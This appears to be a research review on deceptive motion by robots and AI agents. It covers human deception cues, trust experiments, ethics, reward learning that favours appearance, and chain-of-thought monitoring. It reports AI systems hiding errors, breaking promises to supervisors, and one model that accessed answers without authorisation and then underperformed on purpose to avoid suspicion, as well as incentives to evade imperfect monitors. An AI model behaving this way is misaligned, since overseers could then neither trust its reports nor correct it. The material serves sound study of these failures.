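Sverker Runeson and Gunilla Frykholm gave the best-known explanation of how observers see through a faked movement. In their experiments, people watched someone lift a box from the floor to waist height and could judge its weight even though they saw only reflective patches on the lifter's head and main joints. In 1983, Runeson and Frykholm asked lifters to pretend that the box was heavier or lighter than it was. Bingham (1987) recounts in *Kinematic Form and Scaling* that observers could judge fairly accurately both the real weight and the weight the lifter was trying to suggest.

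Runeson and Frykholm thought that balance revealed the lifters' deception. A person who lifts a heavy box has to lean to avoid toppling over, and someone who pretends that a light box is heavy cannot lean the same way without losing balance. But anyone can choose to lift slowly, and slow lifts did make boxes look heavier. Bingham removed the role of balance by having lifters curl a weight with one arm while a wall and supports held the rest of the body still. Variation in the weight's speed during the lift gave observers only limited information about how heavy it was.

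Even when a person's movement reveals the truth, an observer may pay more attention to a cue that is easy to fake. In the experiments in *Perception of kinematic characteristics in the motion of lifted weight*, heavier loads changed a lifter's speed, hip angle and pauses. When the experimenters varied these cues separately, speed influenced observers most. People can also learn to control more of what their bodies reveal. In Richardson's experiment on disguised walking, people who changed how they shifted their weight hid their identity better than those who did not.

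Deceiving with the eyes can also leave detectable signs. In *Aiming to Deceive*, Wood, Vine and colleagues (2017) tracked the eyes of footballers taking penalties. Players who looked to one side and shot to the other held their final aiming look longer than usual.

#### Whether a robot gives comparable cues

An arm bolted to a table does not have to lean when it lifts something, and its controller can set its speed freely. The arm can point its cameras at one bottle and reach for another without taking longer to aim. A planner can also control every cue that viewers of the real arm relied on in study 4, including its direction of motion and its gaze.

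A robot can also repeat a movement much more exactly than a person can. It could record the first half of an honest reach for the left-hand bottle, play it back, and then turn to the right-hand one. Even the most skilled observer would find nothing to detect in the motion before the turn. The robot has to slow down and change direction at some point, though, and how late it can do so depends on how strong its motors are. In study 2, the planner's smooth curve back towards the actual goal revealed the deception to many viewers.

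Other robots may be easier to predict. A two-legged robot might have to shift its weight before a sharp turn to keep its balance, as a rugby player does. A robot lifting a heavy load with a weak arm may be unable to move as it does when empty. But an observer would need to know what the robot's body requires. Rugby players have bodies like their opponents' and years of practice against them, whereas several viewers in study 4 were wrong about how the arm's joints worked.

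None of the experiments on robots described so far tests this directly. The disc in study 7 has no body, so people could learn only its strategy. The players in the tower game and the people who tried to take an ice cream cone from a teasing arm reported the deception after they had seen how the movement ended. A direct test would show people the first part of honest and deceptive reaches by the same robot and ask them, before and after practice, which were deceptive. It would also have to include honest and deceptive reaches whose first parts were identical, since nobody should be able to tell those apart.

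## What deception does to trust in the robot

A robot that deceives someone may have to deal with that person again, perhaps as a partner instead of an opponent. In study 6, Dragan and colleagues looked at what people think of a robot after its motion has misled them. Based on earlier work, they expected people to find the robot more engaging but trust it less. Studies of games also suggested that players tend to mistake a robot's deception for an error unless the deception is very obvious.

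### One deceptive reach

Twelve people aged 20 to 44 each played a game against a robot arm. They had to work out which of two bottles the arm was reaching for and grab it first, and a faster grab scored more. In two practice rounds, the arm reached directly for one bottle and then for the other, so the players knew it could do both and had no reason to expect one over the other next. The researchers then moved the bottles slightly, to leave some doubt about how the arm would move, and had it make a deceptive reach.

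The players rated the robot on four qualities before and after the deceptive round, using a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Change after deception | t(11) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at being an adversary | Rose | 4.60 | below 0.001 |
| Trustworthy | Fell | −3.42 | below 0.01 |
| Engaging | Rose | 2.45 | 0.032 |
| Intelligent | Rose by 0.75 points | not given | 0.11 |

Running four tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125. The changes in the adversary and trust ratings remain significant after the correction. The rise in the engagement rating does not, and the rise in the intelligence rating was not significant even before it. The paper's discussion section says deception "significantly" increased both engagement and intelligence ratings, which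 its results do not support.

Judging from the t value, trust fell on average by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. That is a large effect, but with only 12 people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.6 standard deviations.

The study also had no control group. Every player saw the deceptive reach in the third round, so the study cannot show how the ratings would have changed after a third honest reach. Losing a bottle to the arm might make it seem like a better adversary, whether or not it won by deception. The players also answered questions, apparently before giving their final ratings, about whether the robot had misled them on purpose. These questions may have prompted some of them to give lower trust ratings.

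It is also unclear what "trustworthy" means when the robot is an opponent. One player thought the deception was intentional but trusted the robot as much as before, because it had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had broken no rules, but trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them. They seem to have been rating how far they could rely on its motion, which is close to what trust meant in the repeated game of study 7. If so, they were right to lower their ratings. The loss of trust would matter more if the same arm later had to hand them tools.

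### Whether people see an intention

Seven of the 12 players thought the robot had deceived them intentionally. Dragan and colleagues classified the other five as believing the deception was unintentional, but two of these thought a programmer had designed the motion by hand. The remaining three attributed the motion to the arm's mechanics. One explained that "it went in that direction because it had to stretch its arm out", although the arm had reached directly for both bottles in the practice rounds. The slight change in the bottles' positions may have made this explanation easier to believe.

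Nine of the 12 saw somebody's intention behind the motion, including the two who attributed the trick to a programmer rather than the robot. Like those two, Sætra (2021) holds people responsible. In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, he argues that a robot cannot itself deceive and is only the means by which its producer or owner does so, even if nobody could have predicted exactly what it would do.

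Surprise may lead people to look for an intention behind a robot's behaviour. Terada and Ito (2011) had people play a Japanese children's game, *Darumasan ga Koronda*, with a robot that seemed too unintelligent to chant and move quickly. When its behaviour suddenly changed, players felt that it had deceived them. The robot used its behaviour to hide an ability rather than a destination. Terada and Ito argue in *HAI for Deceiving People* (2011) that when a robot behaves unexpectedly, people realise their current way of understanding it no longer works, so they turn to intentions to make sense of it.

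The players in study 6 who blamed the arm's joints had also seen something unexpected, but a mechanical explanation fit what they saw more easily. An arm that swings left before going right might have needed to, whereas a robot that suddenly speeds up must have been able to move fast all along.

In study 6, the ratings changed more among the seven players who saw the deception as intentional than among the other five. The exception was the adversary rating, which rose significantly in both groups, perhaps because the deceptive reach helped the robot win whether or not it was intentional. Dragan and colleagues call these comparisons very preliminary, since groups of seven and five can easily differ by chance. The players also came up with their own explanations, so someone already wary of robots might be more likely both to suspect a trick and to lower a trust rating, even if the suspicion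 itself had no effect on trust.

If the difference is real, people who miss the intention keep more trust in the robot than its behaviour warrants, and they do not learn to be careful. A player who wrongly believes that the arm has to swing left to reach the right-hand bottle will still correctly predict a robot that always uses the decoy strategy, but will be wrong when the robot reaches honestly for the left-hand bottle. The belief also gives the player no reason to doubt anything else the robot does. Study 6 ended after one deceptive round, so it did not test what either group would have done next.

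### Other robots that trick or cheat

The ice cream robot built by Kim and colleagues provides better evidence on trust, because far more people took part and they experienced the teasing and direct handovers in random order. After each handover, participants completed a questionnaire that measures several aspects of trust, including reliability, competence and benevolence. They found the teasing handover more enjoyable and engaging and rated the teasing robot as more competent, but they also rated it as less reliable, trusted it less on moral grounds and felt less safe with it.

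This resembles study 6, where people thought more highly of the robot as an adversary but trusted it less. But the ice cream robot was not an opponent in a contest, so competition cannot be the whole reason deceptive motion lowers trust. Its tricks also involved a lot of extra movement close to the person's hand. People felt less safe even though the rod holding the cone was attached by magnets and would come off in a collision. Some of the loss of trust may therefore come from fast or lengthy movement, whether or not it deceives. An experiment could separate the effects of deception and movement by comparing the tricks with an equally long and energetic handover that never pulled the cone away.

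In de Oliveira and colleagues' tower game, players who faced either kind of feint agreed more strongly that they had fun than players who faced the honest robot. They also tended to agree more strongly that the robot wanted to win, though the evidence for this was borderline (adjusted p = 0.048 and 0.055 for the two feints). The published results cover only three statements, none of them about trust. They support the claim that deceptive motion can make a robot seem purposeful and enjoyable to play against, but they don't show whether players would trust it afterwards.

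Other game experiments involve cheating, which differs from feinting because it breaks the rules. Hart's *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* describes one that Short, Hart and colleagues published in 2010. A humanoid robot called Nico played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and, against some opponents, cheated in three of them. It either claimed a win after losing or changed its hand gesture to win. The people it cheated rated the game as less fair and honest, but they were also more inclined to attribute mental states to the robot.

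People may judge cheating through action differently from cheating through speech. *RoboLeaks*, a 2025 paper by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues that reviews this literature, notes that players can see deceptive actions as deliberate but verbal deception as unintentional. A wrong announcement might be a fault in the robot's vision, but a hand gesture that changes just in time to win is harder to explain that way. This pattern suggests that a deceptive reach should look deliberate, yet some players in study 6 still found an innocent explanation. Players could see the gesture change, so it did not hide the robot's goal as a deceptive reach does.

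The robot in *ShakeTime! A deceptive robot referee* (Vázquez, May and colleagues, 2011) deceived players only through false announcements. It declared who had won each round of a multiplayer game and secretly evened out the wins. The researchers hoped this would make people play longer and with more interest. In *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, the team reports that some players liked the idea once they learned about it, while others lost interest because it seemed unfair. Players were more willing to accept lying by this robot than by robots in general. People may therefore judge a deception by its setting, so approval of a trick in a game does not imply approval elsewhere.

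### Lies and hidden abilities

Larger experiments have studied robots that lie or conceal something, mostly without deceptive movement. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) had 498 people each read one of three short stories. The stories follow a classification by the philosopher John Danaher, who distinguishes between robots that make false statements about the outside world, robots that conceal their abilities or internal states, and robots that pretend to have states they lack.

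| What the robot does in the story | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Readers who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Secretly records video while cleaning a rented holiday house | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Complains to a co-worker about feeling sore, although it has no feelings | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

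Readers gave the lie and the complaint similar scores for deceptiveness but approved only of the lie. Many justified it by saying the truth would hurt the woman. Of 161 readers, 58 said nothing could justify the secret recording, compared with 10 of 169 for the lie. Ratings of a robot's deceptiveness are therefore a poor guide to whether people object.

People disliked concealment most, but that finding may not apply to a deceptive reach, even though Rosero and colleagues classify disguising a goal as concealment. Their concealment story is about filming someone in a house without their knowledge, and readers may have objected more to the surveillance than to the concealment. The stories also differ in who benefits and how much is at stake. The experiment did not compare the same reach in a game and in a warehouse, which would have been more informative about motion.

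Readers often blamed people as well as the robot. In the recording story, 111 of them named the owner or manager of the house as deceptive and 16 named the programmer or creator, while only 32 named nobody but the robot. In the other two stories, about three-quarters blamed only the robot. This may be because the recording would obviously be useful to the owner. The two players in study 6 who credited a programmer reasoned similarly, so a deceptive arm could also reduce trust in its makers.

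Some recent research has even less to do with motion. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026), for example, is about machines that seem more human than they are.

#### Repairing trust

*What happens when robots lie?*, an Earth.com article, describes a 2023 experiment at Georgia Tech by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard. People drove in a simulation while a robot assistant falsely warned them of police ahead. Of the in-person participants, 45 per cent did not speed. After people discovered the lie, the robot responded in different ways, but none of its apologies fully restored trust. The most effective was a plain "I'm sorry" that did not admit to lying.

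A plain apology lets people assume the warning was a mistake. According to research on robots that fail without meaning to deceive, this assumption matters for repairing trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a finding that an apology can help when people blame a robot's error on a lack of competence. It also cites experiments by Esterwood and Robert, who tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations after repeated failures. None fully restored people's trust in the robot's integrity, but the robot kept failing, which may have left too little time for trust to recover.

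If the same holds for deceptive motion, people will regain trust in a robot more easily when they think its arm is clumsy than when they know it tricked them. A company that wants people to keep trusting its robot would then have a reason to encourage the wrong explanation. In study 6, the players who blamed the arm's joints came up with that explanation themselves.

Esposito and colleagues suggest that a robot that deceives people for their own benefit should show apparently involuntary signs of the deception, similar to a person's nervous movements or averted gaze. They hope this will make the robot more transparent and limit the loss of trust. They propose testing the idea in a problem-solving game with students but report no data yet.

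The same signs probably cannot protect both the deception and the trust. If they always accompany deception, people who learn them will stop being deceived, and if they appear only sometimes, people cannot rely on them. A designer could also fake the signs. Sætra describes a poker-playing robot that pretends to give away a bluff when it is not bluffing. Similarly, a robot arm's brief glance at its actual goal could be an honest clue in one round and part of a decoy strategy in the next.

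### Arguments for allowing deceptive motion

Deception is easiest to defend in games and sport. De Oliveira and colleagues argue that players expect their opponents to feint, so nobody will blame a robot for doing the same. They object to breaking the rules, since people would exclude a human cheat too. Feinting is also part of the skill in sports such as squash, football and rugby, so an opponent that never feints would be poor practice. The player who kept trusting the robot in study 6 made much the same argument.

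Consent is less clear when people do not know what they have agreed to. Players in the tower game received no warning about feints, though most people who have played sport would expect them. The ice cream robot's users expected an ordinary handover. Kim and colleagues argue that this kind of trick is acceptable because it is harmless, recognisably playful and always ends with the person getting the cone. That defence relies on people recognising the performance, which may be harder for people who have never seen the street vendors it imitates.

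The oldest argument for robot deception is protection from hostile observers. Wagner and Arkin imagine a valuable robot at a military base that is about to be overrun. If the attackers find the robot, they gain its hardware and information, so it should hide and mislead them about where it is. Wagner and Arkin also warn that people may come to see a robot that deceives too often as unreliable or malevolent. The robot therefore needs a way to recognise when deception is justified.

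Under Arkin's test, which Sætra quotes from later work, deception is most warranted when interdependence and conflict are both greatest. Interdependence is how much each side's result depends on what the other does, and conflict is how far one side's gain is the other's loss. At the base, both are high. When a robot hands a tool to a colleague, interdependence is high but there is no conflict, so there is no reason to deceive under this test. De Oliveira and colleagues adapted these two measures to decide when their robot should feint.

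The test can identify when deception would help the robot's side, but someone still has to judge whether that side should win. A burglar's robot hiding from a security guard, for example, faces just as much conflict and interdependence as the robot at the base. The test also leaves out bystanders, who may see the same misleading movement and step into the robot's actual path.

Deception in physical therapy requires a different justification, because the patient and the robot are not in conflict. Dragan and colleagues mention that patients could be tricked into exerting more force, citing a study that distorted patients' visual feedback rather than the robot's path. The argument for this is that the patient benefits and could agree beforehand to some misleading feedback without knowing when it will occur. In *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, Rogers (2024) defends lies that benefit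 others on similar grounds, pointing out that the truth is not always helpful and that people lie to help one another. Still, a patient who discovers the trick may doubt the robot when it accurately warns of an unsafe movement.

### The argument that distrust spreads

Even if a deception helps everyone directly involved, it might make people less trusting in general. Sætra argues that cooperation depends on people assuming by default that others are truthful. Robots that deceive people weaken this assumption, because people who have trusted and been let down are less likely to trust again. The distrust could spread from robots to other people, since those who lose faith in one established form of cooperation may become suspicious of other forms.

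Sætra also describes a slower process. If deceptive robots exploit people's responses to social cues, people who respond less will be harder to deceive and may do better. Over time, this could favour less trusting cultures and, through evolution, less trusting people. This can happen without anyone noticing the deception, so it could affect even people who attribute a robot's misleading motion to its joints.

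Sætra accepts that not all deception is wrong, and counts it as betrayal only when people had reason to expect the truth, so a feint in a game would not qualify. But in Study 6, several players lost trust in the robot while agreeing that it had kept to the rules. This suggests that deception can reduce trust even when people don't feel betrayed, because they can still conclude that the robot is capable of tricking them.

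The evidence that deception damages trust beyond the robot responsible is much weaker. Study 6 and the ice cream experiment both measured trust in the robot that had just deceived the person. Sætra is concerned about social robots in general, especially ones that imitate feelings and eye contact. The argument that the damage could spread to human relationships rests on general theories of cooperation, and Sætra calls for research on this link. The referee experiment gives some reason to doubt that distrust spreads easily, since players held that robot to a different standard from robots in general, but this difference was in what they accepted and may not extend to whom they trust.

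A direct test would have people play against either a feinting or an honest robot, then work on a shared task with the same robot, a different robot or another person. If the feints reduced cooperation only with the robot that made them, using separate robots for games and work might be enough to limit the harm. If they also reduced cooperation with the other person, even an innocent game would cause the harm that Sætra describes.

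## Deceptive motion that no one designed

The deceptive robots described so far misled people because somebody designed them to. A robot can also mislead people without a deceptive objective, either by accident, when its planner ignores how the motion looks, or through training, when its reward depends on how its behaviour looks to a person.

### Accidental deception

Many motion planners only have to move the arm to its target without hitting anything. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues call this functional motion in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*. They produced it with a standard method that grows a tree of randomly sampled arm positions until a branch connects to the target, then shortens the path a little. The method doesn't account for an observer. The arm may twist and turn on the way, and it can seem to be reaching for the wrong object until the very end.

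In a 2015 experiment, 18 people each prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup and the participant gathered ingredients from bins of the matching colour, so it helped to work out early which cup the robot was reaching for. Each participant worked with three types of motion (functional, predictable and legible), which were introduced only as "programs" and lasted equally long. The main comparison used an order for which the two possible cups were close together and far from the robot.

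Participants took significantly longer to identify the cup with functional motion than with predictable motion. With legible motion, they took a third less time than with predictable motion. The researchers call the functional motion "somewhat deceptive". In photographs taken at the same point in each reach, a participant is already working during the legible motion but is leaning back and waiting during the functional one.

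The planner produces a different path each time it runs, so the researchers generated a small set and deliberately used the path with the lowest legibility score. The experiment therefore shows how much such a path can disrupt teamwork, but not how often the planner produces one.

Some participants thought the functional motion was intentional. One said the robot "tricked me", and another said it had "a mind of its own, along with its own agenda". But in study 6, some players blamed a deliberately deceptive reach on the arm's mechanics. So people can mistake accidental deception for deliberate deception, and the reverse. Participants also trusted the robot less when it used functional motion, although its erratic movement may have lowered their trust even when it did not mislead them.

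Dragan and colleagues point out in their paper on deceptive motion that a robot that can plan such motion can also measure and avoid accidental deception. Suppose a random planner in the running example sends the robot through (−1, 1.5) on its way to (3, 4). At that point, the observer model gives the actual goal a probability of only 0.18. The robot could reject this path, or generate several and keep the most legible, the opposite of the choice made for the tea experiment.

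Such a check is only as reliable as the observer model, which ignores obstacles and cannot represent hovering. The check also requires a list of the objects people think the robot might be reaching for. On a crowded table, every possible path may be misleading for a while.

### Training on an observer's judgement

A robot can also learn misleading behaviour from the people who judge it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which an agent starts by acting at random and a person repeatedly picks the better of two short clips of its behaviour. A program finds the reward function that best explains the person's choices, and the agent learns by trial and error to earn more of that reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

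In another task, the researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but it learned to block the camera's view of it, which looked like a grasp on screen. The evaluators could not judge depth well enough to notice. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual guide.

The hand could learn this without a model of the evaluators. Random movement will sometimes bring a hand into line with an object. If evaluators prefer those clips, the learned reward for such positions rises, and further training makes them more common. The evaluators' mistakes can thus steer the agent towards misleading behaviour, as the observer model does in a deceptive planner. The false belief was also of a different kind, because the evaluators knew what the hand was supposed to do but were wrong about whether it had done it.

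### When looking better earns more reward

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, showed when training on human judgements favours appearance over results. In their model, each behaviour has a true value to the person, but the person sees only part of what happened. They form a belief about the rest and judge the behaviour by its expected value under that belief, which we can call its apparent value. Standard training assumes that the person saw everything, so given unlimited comparisons, it selects the behaviour with the highest average apparent value.

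The person can make two kinds of error:

overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the agent's behaviour with a reference behaviour. Deceptive inflation raises both the average overestimation and the average apparent value. Overjustification reduces the average underestimation but also lowers the average true value, because the agent gives up too much to make a good impression. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing past work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

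They prove that if training selects a behaviour that is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour does not have the highest apparent value, the selected behaviour must show at least one of these failures relative to the best one. A behaviour's apparent value minus its true value equals its overestimation minus its underestimation. This difference is larger for the selected behaviour than for the best one, because the selected behaviour looks better but has lower true value. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

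In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on a graphics chip. Installing the driver earns 1 point and a working CUDA installation earns another 10, while a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages. Suppose a hidden failure loses 1 more point and the installation works half the time. If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the person reading it thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after the driver or hid a failed CUDA installation.

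| What the agent does after installing the driver | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A successful installation is worth 11 in total, and the person can see it in the log. A hidden failure is really worth −5, but the person averages this with the 1 point for stopping and values it at −2. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5, the average of 11 and −2, so training selects it even though logging them is actually worth more.

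With these numbers, training would select open logging if the person thought the probability that a silent log meant a hidden failure was above five-sixths. But suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time and the person is 90 per cent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Stopping after the driver is best, with a true value of 1, but its apparent value is −4.4. An openly logged attempt to install CUDA has a true and apparent value of −2.5. Training therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because the log shows that the agent hid nothing.

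The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees. It also assumes that the person chooses between behaviours probabilistically, and is more likely to choose the one with the higher apparent value when the difference is bigger. Real people are less orderly, and in a complex task they would not form a belief about every hidden detail. The person in the model also doesn't know what behaviour the agent has learned, much like the naive observer in deceptive motion, where the deception depends on the observer not knowing the robot's strategy. An ideal reasoner who knew the learned behaviour would estimate its average value correctly even without watching, so its apparent and true average values would be the same.

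Training could instead account for what the person can see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training had selected the wrong behaviour, and it corrected three. The exception was the case in the table, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the person's choices could not show how much each kind of success was worth.

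### Restricting what a person sees in order to help

An agent has less reason to hide errors if its objective is the true outcome. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that receives the same payoff as the person it helps, although only the person knows what they prefer. In one example, an installation again works half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person should not run it. The best assistant turns on logging, which reveals errors, because the person can then run the experiment if the installation worked and skip it otherwise. This raises the average payoff from 0 to 0.5.

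Even so, this kind of assistant sometimes does best by showing the person less. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding random noise, but not the reverse.

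Suppose a person has to choose from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If the assistant can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If two of the six versions listed are compatible, a random choice from the full list succeeds a third of the time, while any choice from the shortened list succeeds. A robot arm could do something similar by blocking a person's view of the tools they should not pick up.

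This reason for interfering disappears if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can freely tell the person everything it knows. Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to remain in practice, because messages take time and people can misunderstand them. They also modelled a choice between products. The assistant could steer the person away from a product by hiding it, but this would also remove information that only the person had. The assistant's incentive to interfere was stronger when it had more private information.

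An assistant may also hide details because people make mistakes. In another example, a person chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better setting, while the full manual also gives its value. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose correctly more often when the difference in value is larger. With the summary, the person knows only that the better setting has an expected value of 4 and picks it 98 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93. With the manual, they pick it 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average payoff of 3.86. The summary's advantage is small and depends on this model of error. A reader who looked up the better setting and chose it would do equally well with either document.

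Their most troubling example involves an assistant learning what a person wants. The assistant needs to know whether the person prefers computers built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, but the only two machines available have ordinary processors. It makes one look like a graphics machine, watches which one the person picks, and uses what it learns to choose for that person later. The assistant has no incentive to deceive if it and the person can exchange messages freely, or if the person is willing to signal the preference through an otherwise pointless choice.

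Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities, so interference leaves them less certain but not mistaken. Someone who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. This argument applies only to people who know how the assistant behaves, since a person who takes the disguised computer at face value does believe something false.

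### Pleasing a grader and misleading an observer

Developers train current language models partly by having a grader, often automated, score their outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this teaches models to do whatever they believe the grader rewards. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it has learned this.

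The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on opposite claims about what its grader and users preferred. The claims appeared in thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For example, one copy's documents might state that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred single ones, while the other copy's documents stated the reverse. If each copy then tended to use the style its grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

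Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against the company's leadership. This increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Choices between users and leadership changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any preference in the documents.

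Another test involved honesty. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use an editing tool, but it could finish its task only with that tool. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. With the preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 per cent. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar pattern.

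The evidence of a trend comes from one training run of a model that newer systems have overtaken, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check. However, they found a related effect in models that had learned to cheat when other researchers trained them on coding tasks. One of these, a version of gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference on a question of coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

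A model can please its grader without misleading anyone, for example by choosing a particular style of quotation mark. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and when it broke the promise, it misled the supervisor rather than the grader. In the 2017 grasping task, however, the hand misled the people who judged it.

Højmark and colleagues do not count a system as reward-seeking if it earns a high reward without representing its grader. Their example is an agent in a boat-racing game that keeps circling to hit targets for points and never finishes the race. The grasping hand probably belongs in the same category, because it gave people a false belief but nothing suggests that it represented what they believed.

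A planner for deceptive motion, by contrast, predicts what an observer will conclude from a movement and selects the movement because that conclusion is false. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a language model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, came closer to this. It gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

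Researchers could look for this difference in a robot hand by moving the camera. If the hand had only learned one rewarded position, it would keep blocking the old line of sight until further training changed its behaviour. It would move into the new line of sight at once if its controller calculated what the evaluators could see. The test would be less conclusive if the camera had moved during training, because the hand might have learned a separate position for each view.

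## What readable intentions can show about an AI agent's safety

Many people hope that an AI agent will be safer if they can tell what it is trying to do, because they could then stop it before it does harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Dragan co-wrote, applies this idea to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An automated monitor could check this chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Developers could then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate it further.

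Readable intentions help with safety only if the observer reads them correctly and early enough to act. Making an intention readable also does not improve it. If a robot reaches legibly for something it should not touch, someone still has to stop it.

### The argument from dual use

Research on deceptive motion suggests an objection based on how roboticists measure legibility. The score averages the probability that an observer gives to the robot's actual goal, so calculating it requires knowing that goal. The robot's planner has that information, as does a researcher who assigned the goal, but a person watching an unfamiliar robot doesn't and so can't use the score to check whether it is moving legibly.

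That person can judge only by their own confidence. In the running example, the average probability of whichever goal looks more likely at each moment, weighted as in the legibility score, is 0.81 for the legible path through (2.5, 2) and 0.82 for the deceptive path through (−2.5, 2). An observer whose beliefs matched the model's predictions would therefore feel about equally sure in both cases. On the deceptive path, however, they would favour the wrong goal for nearly two-thirds of the trip, making them what Dragan and colleagues call "confidently wrong".

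The planner uses the same observer model for legible and deceptive paths, so a robot that is good at making its goal clear is also well equipped to hide it. Which it does depends on its motive. A planner built by Yammanuru and colleagues, for example, informs friendly observers and misleads hostile ones. An observer would need to know the robot's motive to tell whether it is informing or misleading them, but that motive is what they hoped to learn from its behaviour.

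### What the argument assumes

The point about the score holds for every agent because it follows from the definition, but it limits only what an observer can know during the motion. Once the arm has picked up a bottle, anyone with a recording can calculate how legible the reach was. A long record of legible reaches is some evidence that the next one will be legible, unless the robot behaves differently when more is at stake.

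A robot needs a capable planner and an accurate observer model to produce false confidence reliably. Even then it can fail, as the decoy path did near the end in study 2. Misleading someone occasionally takes less skill, and the randomly planned reaches in the tea experiment did so without any observer model.

How much observers should lower their confidence depends on how common deception is. Suppose the two goals are equally common, 90 per cent of robots take the legible path and 10 per cent take the deceptive one. Legible robots going to the right-hand goal and deceptive robots going to the left-hand goal both pass through (2.5, 2). An observer who sees a robot there should give the right-hand goal a probability of 0.9, rather than the observer model's 0.98. If half of the robots deceive, the probability is 0.5, so the motion so far gives no information about which goal the robot is heading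 for.

The agent's motive is a problem only if its interests conflict with the observer's. Training can create such a conflict without anyone intending it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, the penalty is 30 and the monitor catches one violation in five. Breaking the rule to complete the task then earns 4 points on average. If the agent cannot complete the task any other way, obeying earns nothing, so training favours breaking the rule. The agent would earn more if the monitor caught it less often, and Baum warns that further training can therefore make it less safe.

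### Replies from work on robots

Roboticists developed legible motion to help people and robots work together, not to catch dishonest robots, and the tea experiment showed that it helps. It can also improve safety, because a robot with the same goal as its user may still misunderstand an instruction, and legible motion lets the user see the mistake in time to correct it.

Assistance games mostly support this reply, except when the assistant does best by showing the person less. But the observer has to know that the goals are shared, and legible motion cannot establish this, since a robot with a different goal could begin with the same movement.

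A second reply is that deception takes effort and fails near the goal. In the running example, a guard who can react within the last 3 units of the robot's approach is safe even if the robot is hostile. People who need more time, like the players who lost to the feinting robot in the tower game, have less protection.

Observers can also learn to expect deception, as many people in study 7 did when the disc always used a decoy. But they learned much less from a mix of honest and deceptive motion. They could learn only because they saw where each motion ended.

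### How far the replies apply to software agents

A software agent may reach its goal without anyone seeing it. A robot arm reveals its goal when it grasps a bottle, but a program can pass every test people run and still contain a deliberate flaw. The deception then does not have to end by a particular time, and an observer who never sees the outcome cannot learn from it. Misleading people may also be easier for a language model, which only has to write a sentence, than for a robot, which has to travel out of its way to suggest a false goal.

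The closest counterpart to the robot's physical limits is a limit on what a language model can do without writing. Most current models are transformers, which pass information through a stack of layers, only from earlier to later, each time they produce a piece of text. To use a later layer's result in an earlier layer, the model has to write text and read it back. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the last must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. If a model needs such a series to plan something harmful, some of the plan has to appear in the text.

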